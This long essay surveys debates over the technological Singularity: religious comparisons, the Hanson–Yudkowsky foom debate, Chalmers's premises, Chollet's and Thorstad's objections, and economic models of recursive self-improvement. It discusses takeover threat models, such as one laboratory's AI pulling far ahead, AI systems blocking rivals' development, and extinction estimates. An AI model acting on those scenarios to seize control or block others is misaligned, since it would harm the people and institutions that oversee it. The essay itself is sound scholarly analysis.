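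Ali also suggested that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for keeping white people dominant when others challenge them. His history adds to Geraci's, and he was right that mostly white, male Westerners had shaped the story. But these facts can't show what the talk is for. He would need to show, for instance, that fear of AI rises and falls with challenges to white power rather than with advances in AI. Critics of "TESCREAL", a label for transhumanism and several related movements, have since made their own arguments about whose interests such talk serves.

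In *Technological Singularity*, the anthropologist Mareš (2026) draws on another genealogy, from Oliver Krüger's *Virtual Immortality* (2021). Krüger places Kurzweil and Moravec at the end of a long line of believers in progress. Many of those in eighteenth-century Britain were devout; the chemist Joseph Priestley, for example, thought scientific progress was part of God's plan. The line later included the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought all minds would eventually converge on God at an "Omega Point". Kurzweil's stages of evolution, which end with intelligence filling the universe, closely resemble Teilhard's.

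But similar ideas don't always have a common source. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg argued that the modern idea of progress developed independently of the Christian idea of salvation. Someone who sees computers improve every year could likewise come to expect much better ones without being influenced by Teilhard.

### Comparing the two stories

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a narrower comparison in the same 2012 issue of the journal *Zygon* as Hughes. He compared Kurzweil with popular American Christian writers such as Hal Lindsey, who expected the end within a generation. Many of these Christians expect the Rapture to come before a time of suffering.

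The two stories are most alike in their timing. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030, and Kurzweil predicts the Singularity in 2045. Religious prophets also tend to expect the end soon, often in their own lifetimes.

Accounts of the Singularity, like apocalyptic religions, can also predict that everything will change. Kurzweil expected the Singularity to end hunger, climate change and ageing, and eventually to wake up the universe. But More expected a surge that would reach people in stages, and an intelligence explosion might not transform anything outside AI research at first.

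Hughes thought most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind. Moravec warned that people who stay too long on Earth might be "eaten" by their more advanced neighbours, who would want their matter and energy. In the Christian version, though, being saved depends on faith or conduct, while access to a new technology depends mostly on money and location. Governments can widen that access, as they do when they pay for vaccines.

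Believers in the Singularity disagree most about whether anyone can influence it. Kurzweil resembles a premillennialist, since he thinks wars and depressions have not slowed the trend. Yudkowsky, who set out to bring it about himself, was closer to a postmillennialist. Vinge thought governments could not prevent the Singularity, but that technical problems might.

This variety is a problem for the comparison, because if both passive waiting and frantic work are symptoms of millennialism, almost nothing a Singularitarian does could count against the diagnosis. Hughes mostly avoids this problem by describing a healthy response, which is to discuss the danger in public and press for policies that deal with it.

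How people respond when a predicted date fails is a better test. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1843 or 1844. When he did not, some decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. Their group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Yudkowsky, by contrast, publicly gave up his theory of machine morality before his target dates arrived. Kurzweil's most important dates are still to come. If no machine can match human intelligence by the end of 2029, the test will be whether he changes his theory or only redefines what he predicted.

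### Whether the likeness counts against the forecast

Most Singularitarians reject the comparison angrily, according to Hughes. He quoted a list of differences from Wikipedia, which he supposed a Singularitarian had written. It concedes some similarities, but says Singularitarians differ from believers in the Rapture in these ways:

- They rely on reason and evidence, and expect a natural event that people cause.
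- They think the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do.
- They expect no privileges for insiders and no revenge on unbelievers.
- They do without religious trappings and don't imagine the new minds as human.

Some of these claims are true only of some Singularitarians. Vinge thought the outcome was uncertain, but Kurzweil sounds much surer. Kurzweil has also called his work a "spiritual quest", and Mormon transhumanists such as Cannon do not want to give up religion. Nobody seems to promise revenge on unbelievers. This difference is important because fear of punishment gives people a reason to believe that has nothing to do with evidence. Listing the claim to rely on evidence does not resolve the dispute over whether it is true.

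A more basic reply is that the comparison commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. But in the 1960s astronomers found the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and most physicists accepted the theory, now called the Big Bang.

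In his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci made an argument that partly escapes this objection. He noted that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asked why anyone should believe the latest ones. A track record is legitimate evidence, but what it shows depends on which predictions a forecaster groups together. Forecasts of the end of the world have a very poor record, while forecasts that extend a measured technical trend for a few years have a mixed one, and the Singularity belongs partly to both groups.

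A track record also matters less as direct evidence builds up. Suppose one person starts with a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion because the idea resembles apocalyptic religion, while another ignores the resemblance and starts with 10 percent. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. The first should move to about 9 percent and the second to about 53 percent, so the resemblance still makes a large difference. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, both would end up above 90 percent.

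Geraci accepted that measured progress was "more promising" than a vision in the night. He objected that people who extend a trend can't foresee surprises and tend to ignore economic limits. He added that Kurzweil's work at Google, which involved suggesting quick replies to emails, was a very long way from godlike machines. That last point is much less convincing now, given what AI systems can do, though it still holds for uploading, which nobody is close to achieving. His warning about economic limits doesn't depend on what AI could do in 2018.

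The futurist David Wood gives a fuller reply to the critics. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, a chapter from his book on the subject, lists seven faults among enthusiasts:

1. They name exact dates.
2. They treat a particular outcome as certain.
3. They oversell favoured methods, companies and people.
4. They brush aside the risks.
5. They use "Singularity" for several different things.
6. They oppose all regulation.
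7. They neglect nearer problems.

Wood criticizes exact dates as harshly as any critic, comparing them to the prediction of a rapture in 1843. He puts the chance of AI as generally capable as a person at about 10 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. He argues that critics notice the faults and wrongly attribute them to the whole subject.

He is right that this conclusion doesn't follow. But Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to make the Singularity famous, shows at least the first two faults, so they can't all be confined to a fringe. Critics who attack exact dates and guaranteed happy endings are attacking what most of the public has heard.

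In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood then questions the critics' motives, roughly as they had questioned his. He suggests that many of them fear death and human extinction, or want to believe that souls survive, and so grasp at reasons to think AI will not amount to much. That is probably true of some, but a fear of death can't show that the critics are wrong, just as a longing for salvation can't show that Kurzweil is. Wood seems to partly recognise this, because he adds that the arguments still have to stand up rationally.

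### The biases it would predict

The comparison is more useful for predicting how Singularitarians will go wrong. People who believe something partly because it satisfies a longing are likely to err in a particular direction, and others can check for those errors. Hughes recommended that people who think about catastrophe check themselves for such errors, as a kind of "historically informed cognitive therapy".

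One such bias would be to expect the great event just in time to benefit from it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly suggested in 2007 that people who predict electronic immortality usually place it within their own expected lifetimes. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, seems to fit. But when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of AI in 2012, they did not find this pattern. Instead, forecasters of all kinds tended to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. That is also a bias, but a longing for immortality doesn't explain it very well. Forecasters may simply favor a date that is soon enough to interest people and too far off for anyone to check.

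If the comparison with apocalyptic religion holds, believers should also collect evidence that favours the story. Kurzweil does badly on this test. Modis's complaints about his milestones fit the prediction, as does Hughes's objection, taken from historians of technology, that he ignored trends that had stalled.

The prediction that singularitarians would neglect politics was fair in 2008, when the Singularity Institute was placing its hopes in a few programmers, but it has since become much less accurate. By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking governments to stop the development of more powerful AI worldwide, and Wood defends regulation by citing safer cars and pasteurised milk. Perhaps they learned from their critics. Politics may also have become easier to think about once there were large companies to regulate.

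Hughes also feared violence. By 2012, anarchists in Europe and Latin America had attacked scientists and laboratories, and had named the Singularity Institute among their targets. He was puzzled that few Singularitarians had done more than give "a couple of dollars" to research on friendly AI, even though many of them thought unchecked computing research would probably end in catastrophe. He thought they had not turned to violence partly because they had not grown up with guns. A simpler explanation is that most people with alarming beliefs also think murder is wrong and would expect it to achieve nothing.

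This record doesn't justify distrusting every forecast of an intelligence explosion equally. For example, it gives readers good reason to distrust Kurzweil's choice of evidence, but not to assume that an economist who models research spending has the same fault.

### Heaven, hell and 2026

At first, critics mostly applied the comparison to optimists. In an article published alongside Ali's in 2019, the anthropologist Beth Singler applied it to both "existential hope" and "existential despair". Her example of hope was a British conference where a speaker proposed using technology to abolish suffering. For despair, she used the web forum LessWrong, where in 2010 a user argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that it had caused some readers psychological damage. The scenario closely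 resembles the religious idea of hell, with a judge, a sin and an endless punishment. But the usual case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on this strange thought experiment.

Mareš likewise treats "AI paradise" and "cyber-apocalypse" as two versions of one myth. He says the important question is how the Singularity works as a story, whether or not it happens. That is a reasonable approach for a student of myth, but a government deciding whether to regulate AI research has to consider whether the Singularity will happen.

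The charge now comes up in arguments about AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 percent. Gilman (2026) responded in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* with an interview with Kelly, who found some merit in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Kelly complained that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to get a little better, unevenly, with new problems at every step.

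Gilman took his title from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring about the end of history within ordinary time. Gilman thinks both hopeful and fearful people in the AI industry are doing the same, and that its chief executives enjoy being cast as prophets.

Kelly accurately describes much of the public talk. But someone who gives extinction a 15 percent chance gives 85 percent to everything else, which leaves plenty of room for a middle outcome. Gilman relays a more damaging complaint, that Hubinger's number seems to have no basis. A made-up probability would be just as bad in a forecast about any other subject.

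Kelly also argued that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before lift-off. He is right that exponentials have the same shape everywhere, but if the growth rate itself is rising, people can measure the rise as it happens. Von Foerster's group did so for population in 1960, although population later stopped following their curve.

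The fearful version also lacks the religious story's promise of a better world. In an excerpt that ThePrint published from one of his later books, Geraci argues that films about the end of the world are not apocalyptic, because a true apocalypse leads to a new and better world. By that standard, plain extinction is not an apocalypse either, and a longing for salvation can't explain why anyone expects it. Other motives might explain it, such as a taste for drama or the wish to be important.

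He adds that believers worry less about the crisis as they look forward to their redemption. This would affect hopeful people much more than those who expect no redemption. A planner relying on a hopeful forecaster should therefore look for risks the forecaster has dismissed, and one relying on a fearful forecaster should ask for a detailed account of how people might muddle through.

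## 2008 to 2024: philosophers test the intelligence explosion

Hughes and Geraci studied why people find the Singularity appealing. During the same years, a few economists, philosophers and AI researchers instead broke the intelligence explosion into steps that critics could examine one at a time.

### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could "go foom", meaning improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a second debate, held in person in 2011. Both men expected an economy full of machine intelligences to grow very quickly. But Yudkowsky thought a single AI might become far smarter than anything around it within weeks or hours, while Hanson expected many firms to share the gains.

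Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret until it can undercut nearly every industry. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to useful tools needing "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones. The small insights, he argued, usually come from a large community of builders and users.

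Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close. One competitor can pull far ahead when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

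Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the programmer's brain. A better mouse helps a programmer but doesn't change that brain, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the thing that does the improving. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. For a self-improving AI, he expected a curve that is "either flat" below some threshold "or FOOM" above it.

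They also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested on past growth, whereas Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI was too new for that. Yudkowsky wrote that you can predict hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because you know what it does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even for something that has never happened. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly argues that past growth rates are little help in predicting the next era unless you can explain what caused them. That is fair, but knowing the mechanism doesn't help much without the numbers, and Yudkowsky had no measurements to show which side of his threshold an AI would fall on.

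### How the forecasts have aged

About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored both men's side predictions. Yudkowsky did better on two. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter a vast number of facts into a computer by hand, and had thought it slightly more likely than not that people would copy human brains into computers before anyone programmed an AI. Large language models have since overtaken Cyc at almost everything, and nobody is close to copying a human brain.

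Hanson's predictions were more accurate on the questions that bear on whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. Most developers settled on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text alike. Researchers can even combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers. Yudkowsky had expected different AIs to have great trouble exchanging what they learned, so that each project's improvements would help only that project. The major advances since 2012 have also needed enormous amounts of computing power, as Hanson's view implied. Yudkowsky had thought algorithms mattered much more than computing power, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's might run on a desktop computer from 1996.

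Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at the board game Go after playing against itself for three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argued that if Hanson were right, no single laboratory should have been able to get so far ahead with such a simple system. He later added that he had not expected more computing power alone to produce such general abilities. That makes rapid progress more plausible, but by a different route from the one he had described, because people were still designing the systems.

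In *Foom Update*, Hanson concluded that the new large models had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and that the best was not much better than the second or third best. The first observation is out of date, since AI companies now use their models to write code for the next ones. The second has held up better, as several companies are still competing closely for the lead.

These results can't settle the main question, because people did nearly all the improving during the period they cover. If Hanson is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would be spread across many firms. Someone who accepts his view has less reason to fear that one laboratory will take over the world in a week, but just as much reason to prepare for very fast growth.

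### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the intelligence explosion to say exactly which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

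1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are much more cautious than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, and someone could accept the whole argument and still expect the rise in machine intelligence to take decades.

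A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into two kinds:

- **Situational defeaters** include wars, accidents, and shortages of energy or money.
- **Motivational defeaters** arise when people, or the AI+ systems themselves, do not want to continue or actively prevent others from doing so.

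The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET about a talk Chalmers gave, complained that "absent defeaters" covers anything that might get in the way. The published definition is narrower than that. If the next system turns out to be too hard to design, nothing has blocked an ability, because the ability was never there, and one of the premises is simply false. (Chalmers admitted that shortages of resources could fall on either side of the line.)

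The motivational defeaters are the most useful part of the argument for a planner because they are decisions that laws and agreements could influence. Chalmers thought they were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. But when he discussed the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because someone else might then build it first. Vinge had given the same reason in 1993.

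For the first premise, he argued that scientists should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argued that people would probably create AI by a method they could easily extend, since almost every computer program can be improved. Sexual reproduction, by contrast, reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

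In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Machine learning, one of the extendible methods he listed, has since produced systems that solve famous open problems in mathematics. The first two premises are now much easier to accept, so most of the remaining doubt is about the third.

### The proportionality thesis

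Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creators, and each machine then designs another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 rounds, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. This assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

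His main evidence was that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while the average person of his time invented nothing important.

An audience member at Berkeley offered him a parody of Good's original argument. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anybody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains limit how much any teacher can achieve. AI designers have more freedom, since they can change the size and structure of the system. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't show that an explosion would follow.

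Another objection is that "intelligence" does not name a single quantity that could explode. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on one scale, because an AI could be outstanding in general and still fail at tasks that people find obvious. Chalmers had already restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only some capacity that improves a system's ability to create systems with more of the same capacity, and programming skill is a plausible candidate. Other abilities that people care about would then rise only to the extent that they correlate with programming skill, or with skill at building machines that have them. The objection therefore limits which abilities an explosion would increase, but does not rule one out. Chalmers found it easier to believe in an explosion of scientific ability than in one of happiness.

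### When the gains shrink

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious reason why the proportionality thesis might fail. In his example, a 10 percent improvement leads to a 5 percent improvement, then 2.5 percent, and so on:

$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \dots \approx 1.21$

This is the gap in Good's fourth step again, with a ceiling about 21 percent above the starting point. How high the ceiling is depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In the following table, capability starts at 1 and the first gain is always 10 percent:

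| Size of each gain compared with the last | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 98% | 2.40 | 21.6 | about 130 |
| 100% | 2.59 | 117 | none |

Only the last row satisfies the proportionality thesis, but the row above it still ends with a machine about 130 times as capable as the first. The two rows would be hard to tell apart for the first ten rounds. So diminishing returns rule out endless growth at a steady percentage, but they rule out a large explosion only if the gains shrink fast. The 98 percent row is neither flat nor FOOM, which suggests that a wide range of outcomes lies between Yudkowsky's two.

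Two years later, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had called the argument unsound because a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least as large as the first. A shrinking series therefore doesn't make the argument invalid, but it does show how a premise could be false. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought the case might largely depend on.

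His fallback argument was that even if machines can't become much more intelligent than the best humans, they might become much faster and more numerous. A being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would think no better than they did, only about 158 million times faster, but to everyone else the result would look much like superintelligence. To rule this out as well, a critic has to show that something other than thinking would slow the work down.

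### Chollet: no mind works alone

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made that kind of argument in November 2017. His essay was first titled "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but his website now uses "Implausibility" instead, a claim that is easier to defend. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which he argues that intelligence is "situational", that a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that the environment currently limits people more than their brains do.

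Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that a human brain is specialised in being human and might not survive a week in the body of an octopus. Feral children, who grow up without human culture, never fully acquire human abilities.

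Yudkowsky's reply, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), shows why the theorem proves so little. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads M times and tails N times. A rule that goes back to Bayes and Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

$\dfrac{M + 1}{M + N + 2}$

After a thousand heads in a row, the rule gives a chance of more than 99.9 percent that the next flip is heads. A predictor that treats every possible sequence as equally likely still gives 50 percent. Averaged over all possible sequences, the two do equally well. But the real world contains regularities, and some minds can be better than others at finding them. Humans, for example, can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, though neither evolved to live there.

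Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to answer the argument from culture. Human knowledge of Go is also stored outside any one brain, in centuries of recorded games and in living masters, yet the program surpassed it starting from little more than the rules.

This is a strong counterexample for Go, but Go is an unusually convenient problem. A program can play millions of games against itself and find out at once who won. Someone testing a new drug may have to wait years to learn whether it works. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a computer can check a formal proof, and AI has advanced very quickly there. AI research falls somewhere between Go and drug testing, since many software experiments are quick but some training runs take months.

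Chollet, then, denies that an isolated mind could set off an intelligence explosion just by thinking. His argument doesn't rule out rapid progress where ideas can be tested quickly. His point about culture has turned out to be half right. Today's general-purpose systems did depend on civilisation, because developers produced them largely by training them on human writing. But one system could learn from far more of that writing than any person could read, so this dependence did little to hold AI back.

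Chollet also argued that exponential growth in programmers and transistors had made computers only "incrementally more useful" than in 2012, 2002 or 1992. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* answers that almost anything benefits people less as they get more of it, so performance can rise exponentially while usefulness seems to rise only slowly. It treats Chollet's remarks about bottlenecks as his only valid argument against an intelligence explosion.

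### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad built his case around such limits in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued against the claim that self-improving machines will get better at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, and disputed only the assumptions about growth.

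He first argued that advocates need excellent evidence for sustained growth of this kind because it is extremely rare. Until they have such evidence, he would give the hypothesis a low probability. This is reasonable, though Chalmers had argued in 2012 that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would be reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it.

Thorstad then gave four reasons to expect growth to slow. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. One of his examples was the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argued that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. But a growing number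 of researchers can keep making more discoveries even as each one gets harder, and AI systems that do research would add to that number. Thorstad allowed that the problem might not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

His next reason was bottlenecks. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of some process by a factor of s, and the rest stays as slow as before. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

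$S = \dfrac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$

If nine-tenths of the work runs ten times faster, the whole runs only 5.3 times faster. If that nine-tenths runs a thousand times faster, the whole runs 9.9 times faster, and no further speedup of that part can bring the whole to ten. This objection is hard to dismiss because it applies however clever the AI becomes. The best reply is that the slow tenth need not stay slow, since researchers can look for ways around it, such as replacing some experiments with simulations. Even if it does stay slow, it rules out only an unlimited explosion, because research that runs nearly ten times faster would still fit years of progress into months.

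Thorstad's third reason was physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together risked overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had accepted that physics sets limits but saw little reason to think that human minds are close to them. If he is right, the limits restrict how far an explosion can go but don't prevent it from starting. Developers can also use more chips when individual chips stop improving quickly. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used for training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, though no developer can afford that growth for long.

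The last reason was that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains. He also pointed out that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. How slow the growth looks depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as Ord's point about Elo ratings shows. Steady gains can also cross an important threshold. An AI that almost proves a theorem is of little use until it improves enough to finish the proof, which can settle a question that has been open for decades. The objection counts against the view that faster chips alone would cause an explosion, but it is weaker against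 a loop in which AI also finds better algorithms.

Thorstad then addressed the arguments for the proportionality thesis. He replied to Chalmers that Turing is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also objected that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are right. They leave the thesis with little support but don't show that it is false, and the 98 percent row in the table shows that a large explosion doesn't require it to hold exactly.

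Bostrom's argument, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses a fraction:

$\text{rate of intelligence change} = \dfrac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes. Suppose the effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which is the growth equation with r equal to 2.

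To justify the falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's Law and advances in software. Thorstad answered that the effort had not been constant, since keeping Moore's Law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. On those figures, chips had become harder to improve. He also thought some of Bostrom's other scenarios, such as an AI that improves by absorbing the Library of Congress, were plausible but too modest. Training on huge amounts of text has since made AI far more capable than most people expected in 2014, but it has not produced a sudden superintelligence.

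Thorstad's correction removes Bostrom's reason for expecting hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't show that growth must slow once AI systems do the research. Research effort would then rise with the systems' abilities, and the pace of growth would depend on whether that effort rose faster than the problems got harder.

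## 2017 to 2026: the research feedback loop in equations and measurements

After Thorstad's objections, the argument depended on how fast research effort grows compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. Economists had been measuring both for years in fields outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, splits growth into the number of researchers and the growth each researcher produces. In fields including farming, drugs and computer chips, progress kept its pace only because the number of researchers kept rising.

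Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already asked in 2017 what would happen if machines joined the workforce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the economics of the subject to their paper, which set out conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate or even explode. The equation that most later authors use is older. Charles Jones published it in 1995 as a model of ordinary economic growth:

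$dA/dt = E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$

In the AI version, A is software quality, roughly how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and economists usually assume it is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

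While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that software can do the whole job and that the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$dA/dt = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$

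This is the growth equation Ord starts from, with 1 + λ − β as the exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises over time if λ > β and falls if λ < β. Recent authors therefore usually define the returns to research effort as the ratio r = λ/β. Both r and Ord's exponent cross 1 when λ equals β.

Ord points out that the derivation describes a "labour explosion", since the artificial researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also work on making them smarter. To cover that case, modellers have to assume how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Nobody knows that number, and a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would.

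### Estimating r

No company has automated all of its research, so anyone who wants to know r has to infer it from the past. If progress has been steady, two growth rates are enough. The growth rate of A is $E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, and for it to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of E has to equal β times the growth rate of A. That gives

$r = \dfrac{\lambda}{\beta} = \dfrac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } E}$

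If research effort doubles every year and software quality quadruples, for example, r is 2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They judged research effort from publication records, and progress from earlier estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and those for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

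Problems with the data bias estimates of r in different directions. Language models borrow techniques from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Existing estimates also tend to leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true r could be higher.

A more serious worry is that computing power grew enormously over the same years, and some software improvements only help on very large computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T also rises. In that case, an r estimated while computing power was growing would be too high for a period when it wasn't.

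The exponents themselves are also odd. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, when the theory says it should at most double. Ho and Whitfill attributed this to thin data and hoped that the ratio was more reliable than either exponent. It may be, but the ratio only determines whether progress speeds up. How quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between the two exponents.

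A different method gives a lower estimate. Cunningham and colleagues looked at AI companies' inputs and found that staff and chips had both been roughly tripling each year. Training efficiency had been tripling too, which puts r at about 1, the dividing line. They count chips as part of research effort, so their estimate isn't strictly comparable with Ho and Whitfill's.

### Whether computing power holds research back

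AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows explosively while the supply of chips stays fixed, most of these researchers could end up waiting to run their tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this worry into a number, the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can stand in for computing power. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing cleverer experiments. When σ is below 1, the fixed input sets a ceiling on research effort. Each case needs a different condition for an explosion:

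| Substitution between labour and chips | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| σ below 1 | ideas that get easier to find as research advances |

Here γ is the weight of computing power in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest went on computing, γ is about two-thirds and r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill made the same adjustment to their own three estimates, and all of them fell below the threshold. The condition in the bottom row is stricter still. Whitfill and Wu think it is fairly implausible that this condition holds, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion unaided.

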